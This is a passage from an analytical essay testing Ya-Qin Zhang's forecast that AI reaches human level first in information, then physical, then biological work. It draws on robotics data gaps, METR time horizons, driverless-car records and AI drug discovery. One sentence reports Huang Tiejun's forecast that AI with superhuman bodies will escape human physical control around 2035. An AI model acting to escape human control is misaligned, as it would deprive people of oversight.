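The paper also contains no trend, survey or calculation to support his figures of 5, 10 and 20 years for the stages. In 2026 he told Yicai that household robots face difficulties because homes are so complicated, that AI in biology needs a longer development cycle, and that both fields will grow explosively once they have the necessary industrial infrastructure. These are plausible reasons for the order in which companies will sell products, but a laboratory could reach human level well before that infrastructure exists.

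### Other ways to order the stages

Many people agree with Zhang that the physical world comes after language, but few put biology third. The article *AI generations* (2025), from a construction robotics laboratory at the University of Florida, divides the field into four overlapping generations. AI 1.0 recognises patterns in information, AI 2.0 makes decisions in digital settings, AI 3.0 acts in the physical world, and a speculative AI 4.0 would be conscious and set its own goals. The article places surgical robots in the third generation and has no separate generation for biology.

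The article gives a starting date for each generation. Physical AI, for example, runs from 2024 into the future. Zhang gives deadlines for the end of each stage, so physical AI could begin in 2024 and reach human level in 2034 without contradicting either account. The starting dates are rather loose. The article's examples of physical AI include work on self-driving cars from 2016 and a fatal crash in Arizona in 2018, and the robot Shakey was already trying to navigate corridors in 1970.

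*AI generations* explains better than Zhang why physical AI is slower. Digital data are plentiful, while a robot needs accurate sensor readings as light, weather and surfaces change. Its sensors and computers cost money and drain its battery, and each additional robot needs maintenance. A mistake can also injure someone. These factors can be measured, but they don't prove that human-level robots need five more years than human-level language.

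Huang Tiejun, the chairman of BAAI, first presented a more alarming set of stages in 2024. Huanqiu (2026) reports that he thinks AI is now becoming superhuman at thinking. He expects it to have superhuman bodies around 2035, when people would lose the ability to control it physically. Consciousness, self-awareness and finally independence from human knowledge would follow. Zhang gives a similar date for the physical stage but expects machines only to match people by then.

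Several people in industry describe physical AI as the next phase. Nvidia, which sells chips and software for robots, has promoted a sequence from perception to generative AI, then agents, then physical AI. Ying Ru, an architect at Baidu's cloud business, says in People's Daily Online's *物理人工智能，加速走进现实世界* (2026) that AI learned to see, then to write, and is now learning to act. China.org.cn's *Deploying AI in the physical world poses new challenges, expert says* (2026) reports that Zhu Konglin of Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications puts conversation first, agents second and physical AI last. Zhang instead treats agents as a trend alongside his stages.

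Ma Xiaojian, who runs a joint laboratory at the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, told People's Daily Online about an approach to robotics in which a language model writes the program that controls the robot. This supports the usual order, because language models must be able to program before the approach can work. But Ma also says that generative and physical AI are two ways of classifying systems, and that the two are merging. A robot that uses a language model to plan its work belongs to both, so it may be hard to say where one stage ends and the next begins.

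Zhang Bo, Zhu and Su (2020) order AI by method in *迈向第三代人工智能* ("Towards the Third Generation of AI"). They call systems that follow symbolic rules the first generation and neural networks the second. They think neither can reach human intelligence alone and want a third generation that combines them. Similarly, one of Ya-Qin Zhang's suggestions for new algorithms is to mix probabilistic and deterministic systems. On this view, progress on language, robots and biology could all depend on the same breakthrough, and then come quickly one after another.

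### The Tong test

Song-Chun Zhu's institute built the simulated child Tong Tong. He and his co-authors disagree with the idea that a machine can become generally intelligent through language first. In *The Tong Test* (from the Chinese word for "general"), Peng, Han and colleagues (2024) argue that general intelligence has to be tested through physical and social interaction from the start. The test places the system in a simulated world with objects and people, for the same reason that psychologists do not assess a baby with a written exam.

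The researchers define a task as a change from one set of conditions to another:

*T* = (φ_initial, φ_target)

For example, an empty cup becomes a full one. Each φ is a set of situations that count as equivalent, because the cup will never be in exactly the same place twice. The platform can generate an unlimited number of tasks by varying the objects, people and actions, so developers can't train a system on the answers.

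The system receives a level for each of five abilities: vision, language, reasoning, motor skills and learning. Cleaning a table might require level 2 in vision and level 3 in motor skills. A sixth result measures its values, which the researchers observe by giving it no instructions. They look at whether it moves a cup away from the edge of a table, helps a crying baby, or hands sharp scissors to a small child who asks for them. Zhang's definition doesn't cover any of this, so a system could meet it by outperforming 95% of people at 95% of tasks and still do nothing until someone gives it an order.

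Peng and colleagues reject any definition that counts tasks. They argue that if 100 tasks are too few to make a system general, so are 101, and so on. The same reasoning would show that no number of grains of sand makes a heap. Zhang avoids the problem by setting a limit of 95%, even if the limit is arbitrary. The Tong test also involves counting, since Peng and colleagues accept that in practice they would have to test a finite selection of tasks.

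Peng and colleagues allow a virtual body in their test, so a system could do well without ever controlling a motor. If a system lacks one of the five abilities, the platform can supply it from a built-in library. A language model could therefore take the test using motor skills from the library, which makes it harder to argue that bodily action is essential to intelligence.

Their real disagreement with Zhang is about learning. They cite experiments in which language models did worse than children at understanding objects, actions and especially causes, and suggest that a system may have to explore the world to learn these things. If that is right, AI could not finish the information stage until it had made a good deal of progress on the physical one. But they were writing in 2023 about models that worked mainly with text, and AI has since learned to use computers and prove difficult theorems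 without a body. Those achievements show that a lot of reasoning doesn't require one, but they are weak evidence that a system can predict what will happen to a physical object.

In practice, Zhu's institute also began with software. In March 2026 it released a third version of Tong Tong, which lives in a simulated town of 12 million square metres with more than 2,000 kinds of object. In one demonstration, it walked the streets and asked other characters for help finding the owner of a lost cat. The institute is now transferring what it developed in simulation to several kinds of robot, according to World Journal's *中關村論壇閉幕「通通3.0」跨越式升級 發布21項重大科技成果* (2026). Simulated practice is cheaper and safer than putting an untrained robot in a real town, so even researchers who think intelligence needs a body have a reason to start with a simulated one.

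## Is physical intelligence arriving later than information intelligence?

Physical intelligence is arriving later, but the delay varies a lot between kinds of physical work. Driverless cars carry paying passengers around several large cities, although people still help them remotely. Robot hands are much further behind, and no robot can handle unfamiliar objects as well as an eight-year-old child.

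### Moravec's paradox and the shortage of data

Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it is "comparatively easy to make computers exhibit adult level performance on intelligence tests", but that getting them to see and move as well as a one-year-old is very hard, perhaps impossible. People now call this Moravec's paradox. The usual explanation is that animals have been evolving the ability to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, while people have done mathematics for only a few thousand. We see and grasp objects without conscious effort, so we underestimate how hard both are.

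Moravec's paradox has only partly held up. Vision is among the oldest skills animals have, yet computers could recognise faces well before they could write a decent essay, so evolutionary age is a poor guide to what machines will learn last. The supply of training data explains the order better. People had already filled the internet with pictures and text, but almost nobody had recorded what their hands felt during everyday tasks such as washing dishes.

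In *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025), Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the material used to train a large vision-language model. A robot needs video paired with the motor commands that produced each movement, and the largest such collection he knew of covered about one year.

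Developers can record a person steering a robot through a task, but this is slow. They can also let robots practise in a simulation, which works well for walking, flying and backflips but badly for handling objects, because grip depends on friction and tiny changes of shape that nobody can model accurately. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but software cannot reliably work out the exact movements of someone's fingers from a flat picture.

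Goldberg calculates that at the 2025 rate of data collection, a general-purpose robot is 100,000 years away, but that rate is very unlikely to stay the same. Ten thousand robots recording around the clock would collect 100,000 years of data in ten years. If the amount collected each year doubled, starting from one year's worth in 2025, the total would pass 100,000 years in 2041. Robots may also need much less data than that, since they can start from a model that has already learned from text and pictures what a cup is for. But the recordings have to be varied, and thousands of robots welding the same car part would add very little. *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026), a January 2026 interview, still discusses the shortage as the main reason robotics had not had a breakthrough like ChatGPT.

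Practice in the real world is also slow. A language model can attempt thousands of programming problems at once while a computer marks the answers. A robot learning to fold a towel can practice only as fast as its arms move, and someone has to crumple the towel again after each attempt. The robot's mistakes are also more serious, because it can break the things around it, damage itself or hurt someone.

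A robot needs a good hand as well as a good control program. The most common robot hand is still a gripper with two parallel fingers, a design from the mid-1960s. Rodney Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, says that nobody has made jointed fingers with the strength and durability that industry needs. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. A company can copy an improved program to every robot overnight, but engineers have to design and build a new hand, then test it until it wears out, before they know whether it works well enough.

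### Why Brooks thinks video is not enough

Brooks has worked on AI and robots for fifty years. One of his companies made the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and another sold factories thousands of robots with humanlike upper bodies. In September 2025 he argued that today's humanoid robots will not become dexterous, however much investors spend on training them. He has a stake in the argument, since his current company makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investment.

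The commercial case for humanoid robots is that they can take over manual jobs without anyone reorganising the work. To do that, they need hands about as good as a person's. Figure and Tesla plan to develop this dexterity by training their robots on videos of people doing everyday tasks. They expect this to work because learning from huge amounts of data worked for speech, images and language.

Brooks replies that in all three cases, engineers first put the data into a form that kept what mattered:

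- Speech systems split sound into frequency bands, using methods originally developed so that people could understand each other over the telephone.
- Image systems look for the same small patterns everywhere in a picture, an arrangement inspired by the brains of cats and monkeys.
- Language models start from writing, which people invented to carry language across time and distance.

Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and play back touch, and video doesn't capture it. To show how much touch matters, Brooks describes two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, with her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long.

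He also thinks companies are wrong to train robots to learn a policy, which is a rule for choosing what to do now based on what the sensors detect now. People often seem to follow a plan, such as opening the box, finding a match and turning it round, and use touch to adjust each step. A robot may therefore have to learn to plan a series of steps as well as to move.

Brooks concludes that the first profitable use of humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away, which means late 2035 at the earliest.

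### What learned control can do

The match films also give some support to the other side. Touch can't be strictly necessary for every delicate task, because the woman with numb fingertips did light the match, and surgeons have operated for years through robots that gave them no sense of touch. A cheap robot that took four times as long as a person could still be useful if it worked all night. But the woman and the surgeons had a lifetime of touch to draw on, and the woman could still feel forces elsewhere in her hand, so a robot trained only on video would start with much less.

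Brooks's own account of language models is another reason to doubt that machines need touch. Researchers had long expected that a machine would need some experience of the world to use language well. Large language models learned to use language well without it, and Brooks says he was as surprised as anyone. A machine with enough data may not need touch either, so evidence that people rely on touch isn't enough to show that machines must have it.

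Developers can also record touch. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Pulkit Agrawal's group built a glove with a robot hand attached about ten centimetres from the wearer's own. The robot hand copies the wearer's finger movements and its sensors record what it touches, so each recording pairs a movement with a sensation. The wearer also feels resistance at the joints. Brooks praises the device because he objects to learning from video alone, not to learning in general.

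Robots can already learn some household jobs, such as folding towels and T-shirts, from human demonstrations. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson on the usual method, in which a person guides a robot through an activity of 10 to 30 seconds hundreds of times, and a neural network learns to imitate the recordings. Making 500 recordings of 20 seconds each would take less than three hours, plus the time to reset everything. Holson explains that folding is forgiving because the hand only has to open and close, a camera can show whether it is holding the cloth, and a precision of one to three centimetres is enough. Buttoning a shirt or cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand, two of the tests he proposes for humanoids, would be much harder.

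Some robots that combine learning with older engineering methods do useful work at scale. Goldberg co-founded Ambi Robotics, whose machines sorted more than 100 million packages in four years and collected 22 years' worth of data. If those 22 years are all sorting time, each machine sorted roughly 500 packages an hour on average. The machines drop a package a few times an hour, so at that rate they succeed about 99% of the time. The packages vary, but the task and surroundings hardly do, which makes sorting much easier than tidying a stranger's kitchen.

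Goldberg accepts that purely learned systems will eventually overtake the combination and produce general-purpose robots. He disagrees with the humanoid companies mainly about when that will happen. He wants robots to begin with narrow paid jobs, collect data while they work, and move on to similar jobs.

### Humanoid robots at work

Humanoid makers promise much faster progress. Elon Musk and Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, are among those who think that humanoids trained much as language models are will be able to do surgery, factory work or household service within a few years, according to The Robot Report. It also reports that Figure put its Figure 02 robot in a BMW plant in South Carolina.

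Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, says that humanoids have not demonstrated any practical work. That seems too sweeping given the BMW robot, but a robot's presence in a factory doesn't show that it works as fast or as cheaply as a person. His more specific complaints are harder to dismiss. He says that humanoids run for minutes on a battery, need help to get up after a fall, and are unsafe to stand near when they walk, and that a person usually controls their hands remotely in live demonstrations. He also quotes a December 2025 Wall Street Journal article in which several company leaders tried to lower expectations, and one compared today's humanoids to the Newton, Apple's failed handheld computer.

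The evidence from unfamiliar homes is worse. In January 2026 Brooks knew of no laboratory demonstration of a home robot getting around a cluttered house with even one step, and six months later he still knew of none. He does not count small four-legged robots, which he considers unsafe around children and useless for housework. He says the "homes" in company videos are film sets with wide, clear walkways.

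Manufacturing will limit the number of robots even if they become good enough. Early in 2026 Ya-Qin Zhang predicted that by about 2035 the world could have more robots than people, counting industrial, social and household ones, according to the World Internet Conference. That would take more than 8 billion robots. Brooks says in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that one of his companies has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. To get from 55 million to 8 billion by 2035, the number would have to grow by about 75% a year for nine years. Launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket grew by 38% a year for eight years, which Brooks considers very fast for a complex technology. At that rate, 55 million robots would become about 1 billion by 2035. The world has other robots too, so the real starting number is higher, but Zhang's date still looks far too early. By June, Ge reports,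 Zhang was saying only that robots might eventually outnumber people.

### How fast driving improves compared with programming

METR's time horizons come mostly from software work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) applied the measure to existing test results from other fields. Horizons for software, mathematics and science questions were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. The horizon for driving, based on data from Tesla's Full Self-Driving system, doubled only about every 20 months.

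METR took the average distance that Tesla owners reported driving before they had to take over, and converted it to time by assuming 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. If a car is equally likely to fail at any moment, and goes *k* hours between failures on average, then

P(no failure in *t* hours) = e^(−*t*/*k*)

This falls to 50% when *t* = *k* ln 2, or about 0.69*k*, which is the horizon.

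In five years, a horizon that doubles every 20 months becomes 8 times as long, while one that doubles every four months becomes about 33,000 times as long. But the driving data come only from Tesla's system, and owners may use it mainly on roads they know it can handle. METR thinks Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, is probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo does not publish the data METR would need to measure this.

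A car also needs to be far more reliable than a programming assistant, because a programmer can discard a bad answer and ask again, but a crash can't be undone. Suppose a system has a horizon of one hour, meaning it goes 1.44 hours between failures on average. For only one in 10,000 hour-long trips to go wrong, it would need to go about 10,000 hours between failures. That improvement requires nearly 13 doublings, which take 21 years at Tesla's rate and a little over four at the faster rate. So even if AI improved at driving as quickly as at programming, it would become useful for driving later.

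AI can improve quickly even at skills where its horizon is short. In the same study, horizons for using a computer through its screen, as a person does, were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning. On one such test, OSWorld, more than three-quarters of the failures in an earlier sample involved clicking in the wrong place, often after the system had planned the right steps. METR estimated that these skills were about two years behind software and reasoning but improving at a similar rate. People succeed on about 72% of OSWorld's tasks, and Epoch AI reports that the best system scored 72.6% by the end of 2025. Computer use caught up because it was improving fast, unlike Tesla's driving.

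Driving may not be typical of physical work either. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says time horizons across all economically valuable tasks probably differ by several orders of magnitude. METR's results for driving do not show how fast robots are learning to cook or care for patients.

### Zhang's predictions about driverless cars

Zhang expects driving to be the first physical task that AI masters, so driving is the best early test of his second stage. In June 2024, he predicted that in 2025 driverless cars would match an experienced human driver in one large city with complex traffic. He called this the "ChatGPT moment" for driving. He also predicted that by 2030, 10% of new cars would be capable of Level 4 driving, which means driving with no human fallback within a defined area or set of conditions.

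The 2025 prediction was roughly right for ordinary days. Brooks counts five major American cities with a Waymo service that year, including San Francisco, and expects Waymo to meet its target of ten in 2026. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go has carried passengers around Wuhan without a driver. The cars do worse on unusual days. On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo had designed its cars to follow the local rule of treating a dark junction as if it had stop signs on every side, but they sometimes sent requests for a person to confirm that it was safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests came at once that staff fell behind, stationary cars blocked junctions, and Waymo temporarily paused the service.

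An experienced driver would not have needed to ask. Waymo has since had other problems. It pulled back from freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents, and on 4 July its cars contributed to hours-long traffic jams in the north of San Francisco.

Waymo's cars also depend on human help. Customer agents answer calls from the car, and other staff can tell it to ignore a dead traffic light or turn left instead of right. Waymo also pays gig workers around $20 for jobs such as closing a door a passenger left open. Brooks therefore denies that the cars are truly driverless, while Goldberg calls the service Level 4. Brooks's point matters most for cost, because a service that needs one worker for every two cars saves little, whereas one worker for every fifty would mean far fewer workers than a taxi company needs.

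The 2030 prediction looks much less likely to come true. Zhang did not say which market he meant. If he meant China, where people buy roughly 25 million cars a year, 10% would be 2.5 million. If manufacturers there build 10,000 Level 4 cars in 2026, they would have to quadruple production every year to reach 2.5 million in 2030. New kinds of car don't usually spread that fast. Electric cars made up less than 8.5% of American sales in 2025, according to Brooks, about fifteen years after the first mass-market models. They have spread much faster in China. Zhang's best chance is a software update, which could make millions of cars capable of Level 4 at once if carmakers fit the necessary sensors and computers to ordinary models.

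His safety standard, that driverless cars must be at least ten times as safe as human drivers, is hard to check for fatal crashes. Americans have about one road death per 80 million miles driven, so a fleet ten times as safe would have about one per 800 million. Even with no deaths, the fleet would have to drive about three times that distance, or 2.4 billion miles, to show with 95% confidence that it met the standard. A fleet of 5,000 cars, each covering 50,000 miles a year, would take nearly ten years to drive that far.

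Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a company can show a reduction in injuries far sooner. But neither measure covers everything people want from a good driver. For example, a car that stops in the middle of a junction during a power cut may block an ambulance without injuring anyone.

In June 2026, Zhang told Ge that driverless car technology was mature, and that the remaining work was mostly running the cars at scale and getting the right policies and regulations. He expects the equivalent breakthrough for physical AI as a whole in about 2031, so by his dates driving is about six years ahead of the rest of the physical stage.

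### How Brooks scores his own predictions

Brooks published a long list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has scored them every year since. In most of them, he predicted that something would happen no earlier than a certain year.

| Prediction | No earlier than | Brooks's view in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Safe, because Waymo cannot expand that fast |
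| Driverless taxis between any two addresses in part of a big US city | 2032 | Still open |
| A robot that gives elderly people physical help with several tasks | 2028 | Safe, with no solid demonstration of even one task |
| A robot that carries a package from a van to inside the front door | 2025 for a demonstration, 2028 in use | Safe, with no plausible demonstration |
| A robot that can get around almost any US home | 2026 for a demonstration, 2030 for an expensive product | No demonstration |
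| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 (he hopes by 2040) | Very slow progress |

Brooks says his predictions have held up well and were, if anything, slightly too optimistic. But a "no earlier than" prediction is wrong only if the event happens early. A prediction that household robots would arrive no earlier than 2028 would be equally correct if they came in 2029 or 2090. The scorecard is therefore good evidence against promises of these robots by 2025, but weak evidence of when they will arrive. In mid-2026 Brooks also marked several predictions as safe before their dates, which seems reasonable for the robots, given how little time was left and the lack of demonstrations.

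His treatment of taxis is less convincing. Waymo already takes passengers between addresses of their choice within its service areas, which he had predicted would happen no earlier than 2032. He leaves that prediction open because people help the cars remotely, but he doesn't apply the same standard when he scores his 50-city prediction. If Waymo counts as driverless, the 2032 prediction was wrong by at least seven years. Driving is therefore an important exception, where a sceptic with long experience of robots was too pessimistic.

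### Researchers did not expect the delay

AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in 2016 did not expect AI to manage physical tasks much later than digital ones. Their median dates were about 2022 for folding laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker, 2026 for writing a high-school essay, 2027 for driving a truck, 2049 for writing a bestselling novel and 2053 for performing surgery. Essays came before laundry instead, since ChatGPT was writing passable ones by the end of 2022 and robots that fold clothes are still slow.

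Some of the delay therefore comes from surprisingly fast progress in language models. If AI had become able to write essays in 2026, as researchers expected, robots would not seem nearly as far behind. The survey also provides little evidence that specialists always knew physical work would come last.

### How long the delay is

| Measure | Information | Physical | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang's 2025 dates for human level | About 2030 | About 2035 | 5 years |
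| "ChatGPT moment" for driving | November 2022 | 2025, on Zhang's date | 2 to 3 years |
| "ChatGPT moment" for physical AI as a whole | November 2022 | About 2031, on Zhang's date | Over 8 years |
| First profitable use, compared with ChatGPT's release | November 2022 | Humanoids with minimal dexterity: after late 2035, on Brooks's estimate | At least 13 years |
| METR's doubling times | 2 to 6 months | About 20 months for Tesla's driving | Grows every year |
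| Training data, on Goldberg's estimate | 100,000 years | 1 year | Depends on how fast companies collect it |

The four-year gap between Metaculus's two dates for general AI, which is not due to robotics alone, falls within this range.

The figure for driving depends on what counts as the breakthrough. Waymo opened a fully driverless service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, so by that standard driving came first. But Waymo needed about six years to reach ten cities, while ChatGPT spread around the world in weeks. Zhang's date of about 2031 is for physical AI in general, and he gives no date for household robots. Even if household robots had their breakthrough that year and spread at Waymo's pace, they would not reach a tenth city until about 2037, two years after he expected the physical stage to be complete. They could spread faster, since a robot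 that could cope with any home would not need to be prepared for each new city. But homes lack the marked lanes and traffic rules that have helped driverless cars.

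## Is biological intelligence the last to arrive?

The biological stage will probably be the last of Ya-Qin Zhang's three to finish, but AI was good at some biological tasks before it could hold a conversation. Zhang includes both AI for the life sciences and AI joined to living bodies in this stage. Either could advance without the other, so they need separate answers.

### AlphaFold came before ChatGPT

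A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Working out one shape in the laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold, a system from DeepMind, predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids. In late 2020, two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, DeepMind entered AlphaFold in a contest whose organisers keep newly measured shapes secret until everyone has submitted predictions. Its median score was about 92 out of 100, and the organisers considered 90 roughly as good as an experiment.

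AlphaFold had two advantages that are rare in biology. Biologists had been adding protein structures to a public database since 1971, which gave AlphaFold about 170,000 examples to learn from. A structure-prediction contest, held every two years since 1994, also gave every research group the same clear score. Programming and mathematics have similarly plentiful examples and clear scores, which work on robot hands lacks. As Amodei notes in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), AlphaFold did much better than decades of careful physics modelling.

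This doesn't refute Zhang, whose dates are for the end of each stage. AlphaFold did not complete the biological stage, just as Deep Blue's victory at chess did not complete the information stage. A drug developer can't tell from a protein's shape whether blocking that protein would treat a disease, or whether the molecule that blocks it would damage the liver. But AlphaFold is strong evidence that AI can be useful in biology before it masters language and movement.

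Newer models can also produce designs. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, was trained on about 9 trillion base pairs, the "letters" of DNA. Researchers used it to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, then built the most promising ones. Some worked and killed *E. coli*. Collison, in *Arc Discoveries*, calls them the first functional genomes generated by AI. Each has only 11 genes, compared with about 20,000 in a person. Felix's *How real is AI-enabled biology* distinguishes producing a working design from understanding why it works. A working design is enough for some purposes, but someone still has to build the candidates to find out which ones work.

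General-purpose models have started to do this kind of work too. In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, two versions of Claude designed proteins to attach to 15 targets with very little human help. More than 20% of the designs succeeded overall, but the rate was as high as 90% for some targets and zero for others. Many of the targets were already well studied, so new ones may be harder. Still, progress on language models now seems to carry over to biology, which should bring Zhang's first and third stages closer together.

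### Predicting what a cell will do

Drug developers want to know what happens inside a cell when they make one of its genes more or less active. Several groups have trained large models on measurements from millions of cells to try to predict this. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders compared seven such models with deliberately crude rules in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (2025).

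In one test, they used experiments in which biologists had raised the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes in a line of cancer cells. The models learned from all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the results for the other half. The rule they had to beat simply adds the two separate effects:

predicted result for A and B = result for A + result for B − result with no change

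If changing gene A raises the activity of a third gene by 2 units on the logarithmic scale that biologists use, and changing gene B raises it by 1, the rule predicts that changing both will raise it by 3. Every model made substantially larger errors than this rule.

Biologists most want to find surprises, such as two genes that partly cancel each other out, but the rule can never predict them. Ahlmann-Eltze and his co-authors found 5,035 such surprises among 124,000 possible cases. The models predicted them no better than a baseline that always predicts no change. Three of the models made nearly the same prediction for most genes whatever the biologists had done to the cell.

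The researchers also tested genes whose activity nobody had changed in the training data. No model consistently beat the average of the training results. The best method was a simple linear model trained on experiments with a different cell line. Training on millions of undisturbed cells helped very little, while training on cells with a changed gene helped a lot. As in robotics, somebody has to intervene in the physical world to get the useful data.

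The comparison covered only four datasets, all from laboratory cell lines and chosen because the models' developers had used them, but other researchers have got similar results. At the drug company Pfizer, Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) beat the best deep-learning models with a simple method, as reported in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*. *Systema* (2025) found that simple averages did about as well as three established methods on ten datasets. But a more recent review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* (2026), cites newer comparisons in which large models do better on some measures, and concludes that "the jury is still out". Even if the large models prove somewhat better than simple rules, they are a long way from being able to replace the experiment, which AlphaFold often can.

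### Have any AI-designed drugs reached patients?

Rentosertib is the best-known drug for which AI both chose the target and designed the molecule. Insilico Medicine developed it to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. The company's AI chose a protein called TNIK, which nobody had linked to this kind of scarring, and then generated molecules to block it. According to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (2024), it took about 18 months to get from the target to a molecule ready for the safety studies required before human trials. Insilico then tested the drug on 78 healthy volunteers.

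The next trial, phase 2a, involved 71 patients in China. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes how researchers randomly assigned them to 12 weeks of either a placebo or one of three doses (30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day, or 60 mg once a day). They measured how much air each patient could breathe out after a deep breath. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that this volume rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the group on 60 mg once a day and fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres on placebo, a difference of about 119 millilitres.

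That is encouraging, because the older approved drugs only slow the decline. But the trial's main purpose was to test safety, as Insilico Medicine's *Insilico's AI-Driven IPF Candidate Rentosertib Shows Potential for Biological Age Reversal* (2026) acknowledges, and each group had only about 18 patients. A single patient who improved by 900 millilitres would raise the average of such a group by 50. Statisticians use a rough formula for the number of patients needed to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect:

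patients per group ≈ 16 × (spread ÷ effect)²

The spread is the standard deviation of the changes in individual patients. If it were 250 millilitres, a trial would need about 71 patients in each group to reliably detect an effect of 119 millilitres, but this trial had 71 in total.

The phase 3 trial is much larger, with a planned 320 patients who will take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks, according to Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026). The first patient received a dose in September 2026. The lead investigator, Zuojun Xu, expects approval three to four years after the start of phase 3 if things go well (Insilico Medicine, 2026), so patients could get the drug in about 2029 or 2030. Because healthy volunteers first took it around 2022, testing and approval would take seven or eight years, compared with 18 months for the part that AI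 helped with most.

Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is further along. The biotechnology company Nimbus discovered it with software that uses machine learning and simulates how molecules bind, and the Japanese drug company Takeda bought it for $4 billion. Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026) reports that in two phase 3 trials, 61.3% and 51.9% of patients on the drug had at least a 90% improvement in their symptoms after 16 weeks, compared with 5% and 4% on placebo. The US Food and Drug Administration should decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

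In autumn 2026 neither drug had approval. If regulators approve zasocitinib, people will argue about whether it counts as AI-designed, because chemists have used computer simulations for decades. AI has already helped in a smaller way with an approved treatment. In early 2020 BenevolentAI used it to identify baricitinib, an existing arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for Covid-19, and American regulators approved that use in 2022. But people had designed the molecule and tested its safety years before.

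### A disputed discovery

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 AI agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and chose 20 for a closer look. One agent noticed that in viruses that infect bacteria, one of these genes and a gene for an unknown protein were next to a string of repeated DNA. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes.

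Anthropic named the system ART. Earlier studies had identified the enzyme, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, so the company claimed to have discovered only the wider system around it. People did all the laboratory work. Nobody knows what ART does yet, and Amodei called the finding "preliminary".

Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said he had found the same enzymes in 2022 and that his group had been studying them since. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, he also said his group had identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year before the announcement, using the same experimental data that Anthropic says Claude found by itself. He had uploaded drafts of his thesis and of a paper about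 the enzymes to Claude, and he worries that Anthropic used them to train later models. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biology team had no access to them.

The available evidence can't settle this. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues examined the transcripts of the search and found that Claude had looked directly at the DNA and recognised the unusual repeats. They also found signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This is good evidence that Claude could spot the pattern by itself, but a transcript can't show whether something in its training had made it more likely to look there. Outsiders would have to inspect the training data to find out.

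Even on Mestre's account, AI did in 21 hours what had taken experts far longer, though possibly with the help of their work. On Anthropic's account, the discovery is still mostly an information task. Claude searched data that other people had spent years collecting. The slow part is finding out what the system does and whether it is useful. Amodei points out that biologists had known about CRISPR since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

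### Why biology is slow

Amodei trained as a biologist, and his 2024 essay gives a clearer explanation than Zhang's for why biology might come last. He asks how much extra intelligence helps with a task, and what else limits progress once intelligence is plentiful. He thinks four things limit it in biology:

- Experiments take time. Cells need days or weeks to grow, animal studies can take months, and human studies often take years.
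- Good data are scarce. There are huge numbers of measurements, but they are noisy, and it is hard to separate one cause from thousands of other things happening in a cell.
- Living things are complicated. A change to one part of human metabolism affects many others, so it is hard to predict.
- People impose limits, such as the rules and paperwork of clinical trials. Amodei thinks some of them cause unnecessary delay.

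Suppose a drug takes 5 years before trials and 7 years in trials and approval. If AI makes the pre-trial stage ten times faster, the total falls from 12 years to 7.5. The table shows the results under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Years before trials | Years in trials and approval | Total | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | 5 | 7 | 12 | None |
| First part ten times faster | 0.5 | 7 | 7.5 | 1.6 times |
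| First part takes no time | 0 | 7 | 7 | 1.7 times |
| First part ten times faster, trials twice as fast | 0.5 | 3.5 | 4 | 3 times |
| First part ten times faster, trials take one year | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 8 times |

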